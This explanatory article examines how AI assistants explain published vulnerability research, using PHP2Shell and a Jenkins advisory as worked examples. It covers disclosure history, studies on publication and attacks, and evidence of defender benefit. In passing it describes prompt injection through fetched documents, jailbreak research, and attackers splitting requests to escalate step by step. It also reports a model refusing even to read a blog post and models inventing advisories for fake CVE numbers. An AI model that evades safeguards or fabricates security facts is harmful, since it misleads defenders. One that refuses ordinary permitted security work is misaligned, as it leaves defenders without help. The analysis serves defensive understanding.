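# How AI assistants should handle requests to summarize and explain published attack research

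## What do people ask assistants to do with published attack research?

Published attack research is public writing, including papers, advisories, blog posts and reports, that describes how someone could attack a computer system or already has. Most of it concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let a person make a system do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw.

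Many people now read published attack research with the help of an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They give it an advisory or an article and ask what it means. A clear explanation can help a defender fix a system, but it can also help an attacker break into one, and the request often looks the same whoever sends it.

The volume of new vulnerabilities probably explains part of the demand. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's count of newly catalogued vulnerabilities had passed 100,000 by November 18, 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that the monthly count more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

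### The documents

The shortest and most numerous documents are vulnerability advisories, which are notices that a product has a flaw. Most carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a unique identifier that the CVE Program assigns to each vulnerability. An advisory may contain very little. *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues, 2025) reprints a sample, an old advisory for Jenkins, which is a tool that developers use to build and test software. The advisory gives the identifier CVE-2016-3722, rates the severity as moderate, and states that in versions before 2.3, a logged-in user with several accounts can block logins by editing the "full name" field.

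The catalogue entry behind a CVE number holds only the number, a brief description and some references, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*. NIST, the US standards agency, adds severity scores and lists of affected products in its own database. In April 2026 it limited this work to the highest-risk entries, after submissions had grown by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, as reported in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). Someone who looks up one of the other entries may find no score or product list, and an assistant is an obvious place to ask for them.

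An exploit writeup is a long technical account of how its author found a vulnerability and how an attacker could exploit it. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws soon known as PHP2Shell. The security firm Calif, which had found the flaws with OpenAI and the company Wiz, published a writeup titled *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*. It opens with a comic strip set in 2004 and includes a link for readers who want to skip to the technical part.

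A proof of concept is a minimal exploit that someone publishes or shares to show that a vulnerability is real. A traditional harmless one on Windows only opens the calculator. Others are more sensitive, and timing matters a good deal. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that proofs of concept for the PHP flaws were emerging just as the fixes came out.

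Malware and incident reports describe attacks that have already happened. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's report on the PHP2Shell flaws, which describes an attempt to exploit them on October 17, four days before the fixes. Amazon caught the attempt in MadPot, its network of decoy servers.

Academic attack papers tend to deal with whole classes of weakness. In January 2018, for instance, university and industry researchers published Spectre, a family of flaws in how modern processors predict their next instructions, which could let one program read another's data. Jailbreak studies are the equivalent for AI models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and the studies report which kinds work, how often, and what stops them. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) cites one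 such study, in which Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a defence called constitutional classifiers against thousands of hours of attempts to get round it.

### The readers

Administrators read advisories to find out whether they have to update something immediately. Analysts in security operations centers, who monitor an organization's systems for signs of attack, want to know what an attack looks like to a defender. Developers want to avoid the same mistake in their own code. Security managers need an account they can act on and pass on to their superiors. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) is written for them and includes a timeline and advice for chief information security officers. Students read the same material for courses and certificates. Journalists and policymakers read it too. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times both covered the PHP flaws, and policymakers have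 to judge how serious a flaw is for the public.

Attackers also read published attack research. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst in Google's threat intelligence group, thinks they may find it easier to run language models over patches, disclosure announcements and proofs of concept than to discover new flaws (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what security staff ask language models to do, based on interviews with 25 staff of security operations centers at 17 organizations. Almost all found the models helpful for summarizing threat intelligence, the daily flow of reports on attackers and their methods. One security chief said that "manually processing it all is impossible". Some used models to draft summaries for executives, or to write the rules that monitoring software uses to recognize attacks, with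 mixed results. The researchers recruited only people who had already used language models, so the interviewees may be more enthusiastic about them than security staff in general.

Logs of actual use are harder to interpret. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, summarizes a ten-month field study in which 45 analysts at one organization sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. About 31 percent of the queries concerned understanding, analysing or generating commands, and 22 percent concerned writing and editing text. The larger category includes very different requests, such as explaining a command that an attacker left behind and writing a new one.

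Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, searched a large collection of real conversations between chatbots and the general public. They found 14,727 prompts about security and privacy, under 1 percent of those they screened, and sorted 450 of these by purpose. A third asked for general knowledge, often in the style of an exam question, while 11.8 percent sought defensive action and 6.9 percent asked for help with something harmful or offensive. The team drew 50 prompts from each of nine topics regardless of the topic's size, so these percentages don't represent all security questions. It also left out conversations flagged as toxic and every prompt above 7,000 characters, a length that a pasted writeup easily exceeds. The sample is therefore weak evidence about people who bring a whole document, and it probably undercounts attackers.

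### Six requests

A person can ask for quite different things from one and the same document. Six requests cover most of the ground, here in rising order of what the answer is worth to an attacker, with PHP2Shell as the example:

1. The gist. Two critical flaws in PHP could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in, and many sites went into maintenance mode while their owners installed the fixes.
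2. Who is affected and what to do. Sites that run PHP are affected, and their administrators should update to version 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 or 8.2.35, or to the package their hosting provider supplies.
3. How the flaw works in principle. The answer explains what kind of mistake the programmers made and why it gives an outsider control, without the particulars that someone would need to trigger it.
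4. How to detect its use. The answer describes the traces that an attack leaves in logs or network traffic, perhaps in the form of a rule for monitoring software.
5. A walk through the published code. The assistant takes a proof of concept and explains, part by part, what it does.
6. Completing, adapting or running that code. The assistant supplies a missing piece, changes the code to work against another version or target, or executes it.

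This order is rough. Detection ranks fourth because a useful detection rule must describe the attack specifically, and an attacker can read the rule as a list of things to change. It could arguably rank lower, since hardly anyone would call it an offensive request. The order also considers only how useful each answer is to an attacker, and an analyst on shift may find the fourth more useful than the first three together.

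Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, built a similar scale for requests in general. They call it offensive action contribution, the portion of an attack that the model would handle if it did what the user asked. In their example, a user asks an assistant to scan a private codebase. Scanning for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and scanning for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. The contribution becomes "meaningful" if the user also wants an exploit for any vulnerabilities found, and full or nearly full if the user also wants the assistant to find targets and run the exploit against them. The rating depends on how much work remains for the attacker, not on the number of steps. Linder and colleagues report only minor disagreement among experts who applied the scale.

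On that scale, the big jump comes where the assistant starts to produce attack code, roughly between the fifth and sixth requests. The fifth is harder to place. Explaining code that already works may contribute little, but an explanation good enough to show a reader what to change comes close to the sixth. An attacker can also split a large request into small ones that each look minor, as Linder and colleagues concede, and so move up the list one question at a time.

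### How the material reaches the assistant

Users often paste the research into the conversation. One person interviewed by Thurner and colleagues had to read a log from an unfamiliar network device, so that person gave the model the device's documentation before the log. Pasting shows that the user already has the document, and it lets anyone check the answer against the text.

In other cases the assistant fetches the material. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an assistant that researchers built for the security operations center of a large university, where most of the analysts are students. An analyst pastes an alert or enters a ticket number, and the assistant queries logs, threat intelligence services and the web before it drafts a report. Over 108 tickets, the analysts used 35 drafts word for word and discarded only 10, so material the assistant fetches has a good chance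 of reaching the final record. Consumer products can fetch material too, and the commercial models that Kim and colleagues tested had web search on by default. An assistant that fetches material may show users documents they had not found, or combine several. It also reads text written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in a document or web page so that a model reading it will follow them. Pasted documents carry the same risk if the user has not read them closely.

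The remaining route is recall from training, without a document. Abdullah and colleagues gave ChatGPT only a CVE number and asked for the advisory. For 100 real numbers, 95 of the descriptions were entirely unrelated to the true one and none came close. For 100 numbers that the researchers had invented, the model still produced a believable advisory 97 times. These results are now dated, and a single person did the grading. The prompt also told the model to return only filled-in fields, which left it little room to express doubt. Models that can search should do far better. But no model can recall a flaw that became public after its training ended, so models trained before October 2026 cannot recall PHP2Shell.

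### Where a refusal comes from

Assistants refuse some of these requests, and refusals may extend even to simple ones. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports a June 2026 complaint that the model refused even to read a blog post. Three different mechanisms can cause a refusal, and a user may not be able to tell which one did.

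Developers train the model to decline some requests, and these refusals appear as ordinary replies. Many also run a safety classifier, a separate automated system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous, including some requests that the model would have answered. A company can also restrict accounts, so that users whose identity and work it has checked get help that anonymous users do not. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lists all three among the safeguards for its model Fable 5, along with offline monitoring.

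Anyone who wants to fix a bad refusal needs to know its source. Wording can sway a model. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions and opened differently. An account restriction, however, applies regardless of wording. If the classifier blocked the requests, a company that retrains its model to be more helpful with advisories will see no change.

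### Dual use, uplift and added detail

Knowledge or a tool is dual use when it helps with both defence and attack. Anthropic applies the term to all security capabilities. That seems right, but it also means that an assistant cannot decide what to do from the label alone.

Uplift distinguishes between cases better. It is what an assistant's help lets a person do beyond what they could do with their other tools and information, and the uplift from the same answer can change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal, but a model that finds it today provides no uplift because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

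Added detail is usable attack content that appears in an assistant's answer but not in the document it is explaining. It is easier to check than uplift because checking it requires only the document and the answer, but an answer can have either one without the other. An assistant that fills in a missing step has added detail, but there is no uplift if the step is in every textbook. An assistant that puts a dense paper into plain words may add no detail and still provide uplift, because a reader who could not follow the paper might now be able to act on it.

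Whether an assistant should "explain attacks" therefore depends on which of the six requests it receives, who is asking, and how much detail the answer would include.

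## Why do security researchers publish attacks, and what do they hold back?

Security researchers have argued for decades about how much of an attack to make public, and an assistant could borrow some of the rules they have settled on. Most now practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling a product's maker about a flaw first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. This is a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw, sometimes before a fix exists.

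### The argument over full disclosure

In the early years of computer networks, someone who found a flaw normally reported it privately to the vendor or, after 1988, to CERT, a clearing house that checked reports, alerted vendors and published once a fix was available. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) writes that vendors had no reason to hurry, since CERT would not publish without a fix, and many flaws stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public. Frustrated researchers began to post full details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, and vendors started to fix flaws quickly.

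Scott Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, argued against this practice in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Five computer worms, including Code Red and Nimda, had just caused billions of dollars of damage. All five used flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code and file names. Culp did not think the instructions had helped anyone besides the attackers. Administrators usually protect a system by installing a fix, and he argued that they don't need to know how the flaw works, just as a person with a headache doesn't need to know what causes headaches. Publication hadn't prompted them to act either, since some of the fixes had been available for as long as a year when the worms struck. He wanted researchers to publish which products a flaw affects, what damage an attacker could do and how users can protect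 themselves. This would roughly cover the first two of the six requests described earlier, the gist and what to do about it.

The reuse of published code is hard to dismiss as evidence for Culp's position. The fact that administrators hadn't installed the fixes is weaker evidence, because the vendors' own notices hadn't persuaded them to do so either.

Schneier replied in November 2001 with the idea of a "window of exposure", which is the area under a graph of a flaw's danger over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw and jumps when somebody writes an automatic tool, because people without any skill can then attack. It falls once there is a patch, though never to zero. Both camps want the area to be small, and Schneier thought publication shrank it. Vendors dismissed vague reports as unreal and detailed reports without code as theoretical, and outsiders could check that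 a patch worked only if they had demonstration code. Attackers also sometimes knew about a flaw long before the vendor did.

Schneier agreed with Culp about ready-made tools, writing that it was irresponsible and possibly criminal to hand out easy-to-use exploits. They disagreed about explanations, because Schneier held that research papers and even demonstration code made people better at designing secure systems. Both men had a commercial interest in the outcome, as Culp's employer, Microsoft, sold some of the software that the worms attacked and Schneier ran a security company.

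Notifying vendors before publishing later became normal. Schneier (2007), in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, approved of this, but argued that it works only because researchers can still threaten to publish. He wrote that software companies see a flaw mainly as a public relations problem, so a secret flaw hardly matters to them.

### Deadlines

Two international standards describe the vendor's side of coordinated disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports from outsiders and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the steps in between, such as confirming the flaw and developing a fix. Neither sets a universal deadline, so the people who find flaws or coordinate the reports set their own. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) by default publishes flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, though it sometimes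 publishes earlier or later. It has also long had a policy against distributing exploits because it believes they harm more people than they help.

The best-known deadlines come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. The team explains them in an FAQ that it last updated in July 2025 (Google Project Zero, 2019).

| Situation | When Project Zero publishes |
|---|---|
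| The vendor ships a fix within 90 days | Technical details 30 days after the fix |
| The vendor has no fix after 90 days | Technical details at once |
| The vendor commits to a fix within 14 days of the deadline | Technical details by day 120 at the latest |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | A 7-day deadline replaces the 90 days |
| Any new report (trial since July 2025) | Product, vendor and deadline within about a week, without technical details |

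The trial in the last row is meant for companies that build on other companies' products and have to pass fixes on to their own users. Willis (2025) announced the trial for Project Zero and promised that the early notice would contain no proof of concept and nothing that would materially help someone find the flaw.

Before Project Zero existed, its researchers had let vendors set the timing for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero made 1,927 reports under its deadline policy. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, and Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. It extended only 10 of 2,103 deadlines, and the longest case, the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, took 216 days. The team compiled these figures about its own policy, and there is no comparison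 group. Still, one vendor's response time improved by 40 percent over seven years, and researchers who had tried both vendor-set timing and deadlines prefer the deadlines.

The 30 days after a fix are supposed to give users time to install it. They probably do little against skilled attackers, who, according to Project Zero, quickly work out the details by studying the patch. In open-source software the patch is often public before the advisory. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 catalogued flaws with patches on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that in 97.1 percent of cases the fix was public before the flaw's catalogue entry, by a median of 18 days. In *How Open Should Open Source Be?*, Barth and colleagues (2011) estimated that watching for such patches in the Firefox browser would increase the total time an attacker knew of an unfixed flaw about tenfold.

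### Incomplete exploits and GitHub's rules

Most researchers also deliberately leave some components out of a proof of concept, according to Malwarebytes (2021), although others publish working exploits that a novice could use. Project Zero publishes proofs of concept, and defends this by pointing out that its code usually covers only one link in a chain of flaws. Defenders can use that code as it is to test a fix or build a detection rule, but an attacker would have to do a lot more work to make it useful.

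A dispute in March 2021 showed how fragile this kind of restraint can be. On March 2 Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was exploiting four previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Attackers broke into at least 30,000 servers in the United States alone. About a week later the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept on GitHub that combined two of the flaws, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took it down within hours. GitHub said it did so because attackers were exploiting a flaw that had just become public, as Motherboard reported in *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github*.

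Jang said he wanted to warn people to patch, and he had no objection to the removal. He also said his code did not run as posted, but three researchers said it worked after some adjustments, so the missing pieces would have stopped only people who could not make those adjustments.

Others objected more strongly than Jang did. Tavis Ormandy, a well-known vulnerability researcher, wrote that there is no way to share such tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but that he thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Some critics accused GitHub of protecting its owner. The researcher Marcus Hutchins answered that GitHub had removed exploits for other companies' products too, according to a report that Packet Storm reposted as *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*.

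GitHub then drafted new rules and asked for comments. SecurityWeek reported that security researchers objected to the first draft. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced the final version, which explicitly permits dual-use research and assumes that the people who post it mean well. The current rule lets GitHub restrict a piece of dual-use content in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when an ongoing attack is using GitHub itself to deliver the exploit, usually by putting the content behind a login. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and owners can appeal. On a plain reading, Jang's code would probably have stayed up under this rule, because GitHub's stated reason for removing it was that attackers were exploiting the flaw, not that they were fetching the exploit from GitHub.

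### Does publication lead to more attacks?

Anthropic says the security community has long believed that defenders gain more from responsible disclosure than attackers do. That may well be right, but the studies support it less firmly than one might expect.

Attacks can increase after disclosure. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarizes a 2012 study in which Bilge and Dumitraş used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times. But disclosure tends to bring a patch, press coverage and exploit code at around the same time. In a 2020 study by Householder and colleagues, 4 percent of flaws had a public exploit, and the median time until one appeared was two days. We therefore can't tell from a jump in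 attacks which of these things the attackers were responding to.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, tried to separate the effect of publishing a flaw from the effect of releasing a patch. They matched 328 randomly chosen flaws to traffic recorded by 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers without legitimate users, during nine periods of about a week each in 2002 and 2003. When they compared flaws before and after publication, with still-secret flaws as a control group, publication added 0.74 attacks per machine per day. In a regression that adjusted for differences between flaws, it added only 0.11. The estimated effect of releasing a patch for an already public flaw went from a decrease of 0.48 attacks in the first analysis to an increase of 0.17 in the regression.

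They also recorded whether an exploit was public, counting a written explanation of how to exploit the flaw as an exploit. Public exploits had no significant effect on attacks, but this is very weak evidence that explaining attacks is harmless. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, and the model already had a separate term for nearly every one of those, which left almost nothing for the exploit variable to explain.

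Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that became public through full disclosure with flaws that went through a more limited process. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and spread to more targets, but didn't change their total volume. The effect was larger when many flaws came out at once, which is worrying now that the monthly count has passed 10,000. Researchers don't choose a disclosure route at random, though, so the two sets of flaws may have differed in other ways.

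The most recent evidence comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic used the project to give 13 large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with 26 large firms outside China that did not yet have access. The Glasswing firms disclosed at least two thirds more flaws than before, and the number with public exploit code rose about as fast. But the number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at around 6.5 a month. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws from whatever is public. His counts are precise enough to rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate change. The new flaws may also have been less useful to attackers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publishing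 an exploit.

According to Mosk, of the 9,246 flaws that the Glasswing firms published between January 2024 and March 2026, 4.6 percent had public exploit code by late October 2026 and attackers had exploited 2.4 percent. More than half of the exploited flaws were already under attack on the day of publication, so the first attackers to use those flaws had not needed the publication.

All such work depends on knowing when exploitation began, and the records are poor. In their first measurement, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 40 percent of the supposed exploitation dates were the dates when an exploit was published, because one of their sources listed published exploits as attacks. Correcting this error reduced the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. A researcher who used the uncorrected dates to study whether exploit code leads to attacks would have counted the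 publication of some exploits as attacks.

The evidence that publication speeds up patching is mostly about vendors. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs in which early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner, which fits Project Zero's experience. Jang, however, claimed that seeing an exploit makes administrators install the patch. None of the studies above measured that, and Mosk says his data do not show whether users installed anything.

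Overall, it seems likely that publishing details brings some attacks forward, and unclear whether it adds to their total.

### When publication favours defence

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when published research helps defenders more than attackers. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. It also depends on whether publication draws more people into looking for a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

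Most of these points favor publishing software flaws. Attackers often find the same flaws independently, a vendor can usually write a fix, and an update can carry that fix to millions of machines. A method for making a biological virus more contagious is much harder to counter, because a vaccine may take years to develop and distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe's main conclusion was that AI researchers should not simply adopt the publication norms of computer security, because many harms from AI have no equivalent of a patch.

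The same reasoning applies within computer security. Even in 2001 Schneier opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that cannot easily be fixed, such as air traffic control. Cheap routers and cameras, whose owners rarely update them, are a more common example. In Mosk's data these devices account for most of the exploited flaws in Chinese products, and the first evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the Glasswing firms. Part of that gap probably reflects slower detection. But an old flaw may still be dangerous if the devices that have it never receive the fix.

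Encryption could be a hard case too. If someone found a practical weakness in encryption that people already rely on, attackers could use it well before everyone had moved to a replacement, so Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria would give good reason to hold back the details. But publishing an attack that needs a quantum computer more powerful than any that exists would give attackers little today and give cryptographers time to respond.

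### What the law says

US export rules generally do not cover published information, but unpublished technical help is less clearly exempt. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among several dozen countries, added "intrusion software" to its lists in language so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure and the response to attacks. Katie Moussouris, who worked on the renegotiation for the United States and co-authored the ISO standards, recalls in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that it took years to win exemptions for defensive work. She wrote it to protest the export controls that the US government placed on Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

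Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, researchers may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix unless they have agreed early publication with the vendor and reported it to the authorities. They also may not publish tools made for exploiting flaws, or give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. Vendors must report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, so the government may learn of a flaw well before users can protect themselves.

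### From author to explainer

By the time somebody pastes an article into an assistant, its author has already made the flaw public, so the assistant affects only who understands it and how quickly. Two of the main arguments from 2001 are therefore much weaker. Explaining a published flaw puts hardly any extra pressure on the vendor, which was Schneier's chief reason for publishing, and refusing to explain it cannot make it secret again. Shevlane and Dafoe's point about the ability to understand and apply public information is still relevant, and an assistant raises that ability for both attackers and defenders. Project Zero believes that defenders rarely have the resources to analyse a flaw as deeply as attackers do. If so, explanations should help defenders more than they help attackers, at least skilled ones, who need them least.

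The norm against finishing an exploit applies to assistants almost unchanged. An assistant that supplies a component the author left out undoes the author's precaution for everyone who asks. In Jang's case, the gaps stopped only people who lacked the skill to fill them, and an assistant would help those people most. An assistant will not always know whether a gap is deliberate, but it can leave the gap alone either way. The norm matters less if complete code is already easy to find elsewhere.

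The distinction that Culp and Schneier agreed on, between knowledge and ready-made tools, also works well for AI assistants. It roughly matches the difference between explaining published code and completing or adapting it. Culp would have stopped disclosing much earlier, after telling users what to install. Current practice is closer to Schneier's view, and an assistant that followed Culp would withhold details that Project Zero and many others routinely publish.

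Waiting periods are harder for an AI assistant to adopt. If it refused to explain an attack until 30 days after a fix, it would fail administrators in the weeks when they most need to understand the attack. It could instead delay only its help with working code, though 30 days might be too short. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which the share of systems that an attacker could exploit through a given flaw peaks at 41 percent after 55 days and then declines slowly. The model relies on older data about how fast people write exploits and install patches, so the peak may well come sooner today.

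GitHub's rule also suggests that an assistant should, by default, assume the person has a legitimate purpose, and restrict specific material for a limited time when there is evidence of serious abuse. GitHub can see when an attack is downloading a particular file from its servers, but an assistant usually has to judge from one conversation and whatever it can find out about the flaw.

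## What do defenders gain from an explanation, and what does a refusal cost them?

Defenders mostly gain time. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CyberThreat-Eval*, asked a team of professional threat analysts how long they need to analyse the incident described in one article, and the typical answer was several hours. Few security teams have that much time to spare, and *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) cites an estimate that as many as 67 percent of security incidents go unresolved. But a summary that gets the affected versions or the fix wrong can waste more time than it saves.

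The old Jenkins advisory about blocking logins through the "full name" field is short enough to use as an example of a defender's daily work. The flaw affects ordinary versions before 2.3 and, in the separate long-term support line, versions before 1.651.2.

### Does it apply, and how urgent is it?

The administrator first has to find out whether the company's Jenkins server has the flaw. A server on long-term support version 1.651.2 is safe, even though that number is lower than 2.3. Someone who doesn't know Jenkins could easily misread this, and an assistant can explain it in seconds. But if the assistant shortened the advisory to "versions before 2.3", the administrator would start fixing a server that isn't vulnerable.

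An assistant needs the right document to explain a flaw. When Abdullah and colleagues gave ChatGPT invented CVE numbers, it wrote believable advisories for them. They also asked it whether the numbers were real, and it flagged none of the 100. A document helps only if it is about the right flaw. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked models about 500 real flaws but supplied text about a different flaw each time. The models often took the text to be correct and reasoned from it.

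Newer models read short descriptions quite well. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) used GPT-6 Luna to sort descriptions of flaws by the kind of security failure involved. In a hand check of 100 descriptions, 94.0 percent of the model's labels were right, and it found 86.7 percent of the labels it should have. It gave no label to about a quarter of all 3,888 descriptions, mostly because the text didn't describe what had gone wrong. An assistant can fill that gap only by looking elsewhere or guessing.

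An explanation also helps an administrator judge how urgent an update is. The Jenkins flaw has a moderate rating, an attacker needs a login, and the advisory describes blocked logins but no stolen data. The update can probably wait for the next planned maintenance if five trusted colleagues use the server, but perhaps not if hundreds of students do. An assistant that knows the setup can point this out, so the administrator doesn't have to treat every advisory as an emergency.

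However, models tend to exaggerate severity. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 240 published reports from Huntr, a platform that rewards people for reporting flaws, and compared the models' severity scores with those that vendors and researchers had agreed on. The best result was 49.58 percent of reports rated at the correct severity level, compared with 39.17 percent for answering "medium" every time. Every combination of model and prompt overestimated the severity of at least 45 percent of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. The models often treated what a report said "could" happen as if it had happened, and assumed the worst where the report lacked information.

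Chen and colleagues saw a similar tendency when models had to pick out articles worth an analyst's attention. GPT-4o kept 99 percent of the relevant ones, but only 36 percent of the articles it kept were relevant. Errors in this direction matter because a flaw with an inflated score can push a more dangerous one down the queue.

The models in both studies are old, and the "correct" severity scores are open to dispute. Huntr and the US national database gave different scores to three of the four reports that Feng and colleagues examined closely. One of the three concerned a missing password check, which Huntr scored 8.1 out of 10 and the database 3.5. Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, gave it 6.1 because it inferred an account takeover that the report never claimed. It lowered its score to 4.2 when given a version that separated the reporter's claims from what the test had shown. That version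 contained no exploit code, so an assistant can apparently judge urgency without it.

### What to patch and what to look for

The fix for the Jenkins flaw is to install version 2.3 or 1.651.2, or a later release in the same line. An explanation saves little work here, and an error can do a lot of damage. The advisory doesn't mention a workaround, and an assistant that made one up could leave the server exposed while its administrator believed it was fixed. *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions* (2025), which measures errors in AI-written descriptions of flaws, counts a whole element, such as the root cause, as wrong if it contains any invented information. That standard is strict, but it seems right for version numbers and fixes, because a nearly correct one is useless.

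An explanation probably saves a defender the most work in looking for traces of an attack. The Jenkins advisory doesn't describe any, but a defender could reasonably search for changes to users' full names followed by failed logins. An assistant can suggest that search and write it in the query language of the company's monitoring software.

Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tested this kind of work in *CTI-REALM*. Models read published threat reports, explored logs from attacks that the researchers had re-created, and wrote detection rules. Across 50 tasks and 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.637 out of 1. It scored 0.83 for finding the relevant report and 0.82 for finding the right logs, but its rules earned only 0.372 of an available 0.65. Reading was evidently easier than producing a rule that worked. Current models probably score higher.

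The older models that Chen and colleagues tested were also better at explaining than at technical detail. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 4.6 out of 5 for the accuracy of its explanations of what led to an incident, as scored by another model that the team had checked against human experts. But when the models had to match attackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue of techniques, at most 35 percent of their matches were right. One model mistook the identifier of a code change for the fingerprint of a malicious file, and an analyst who relied on it would have searched for a file that didn't exist.

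Models scored lower on the harder questions in *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a test from Meta and the security firm CrowdStrike. They correctly answered between 43 and 53 percent of its 588 multiple-choice questions about 45 threat reports. Random guessing would have scored about 1.7 percent, because a question could have several right options and a model had to pick exactly those. The models saw the reports as images, and did 5 to 10 points better with plain text. Many questions also required inference, such as working out who was behind an attack when the report didn't say. All the models predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the results are weak evidence of what an assistant can do today.

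More attack detail doesn't always help with detection. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) reports that when a model wrote rules for monitoring network traffic from CVE descriptions alone, it hardly ever included a non-existent address or an unrelated flaw. Such errors rose quickly when the researchers added proof-of-concept code, probably in part because the model copied example addresses from it. The rules based on descriptions alone were valid but generic, so a defender who wants a precise rule may still need the code and should check the result carefully.

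### What to tell managers

Somebody has to tell management about the flaw by the end of the day. For the Jenkins flaw, it would be enough to say that a logged-in user could lock people out of the build server and that the update will go in on Thursday. Assistants can easily write such a summary, but a manager would struggle to spot a mistake in it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts produced together with a model could take less effort and were easier to read. Whoever read the advisory should therefore check the summary before it goes out.

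### Trials with administrators and analysts

Microsoft has run randomized trials of its own AI products with security and IT staff. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) gave some administrators an AI assistant for problems with sign-ins, devices and device policies. Those administrators were about 35 percent more accurate than the control group and took 30 percent less time. When they had to answer in their own words, they found well over twice as many relevant facts.

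A later trial, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), tried to separate the effect of explanations from the effect of sorting. In it, 167 professional analysts judged emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw the emails the AI had classified as malicious first, with its verdicts and reasons. A third saw the emails in the same order but did not know an AI was involved. The group with verdicts and reasons found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the group without AI, or 3.1 times as many under less favourable assumptions. Both figures assume analysts skip everything the AI has cleared. Only 13 to 22 percent of the gain came from the verdicts and explanations, and the rest from not having to look at harmless emails.

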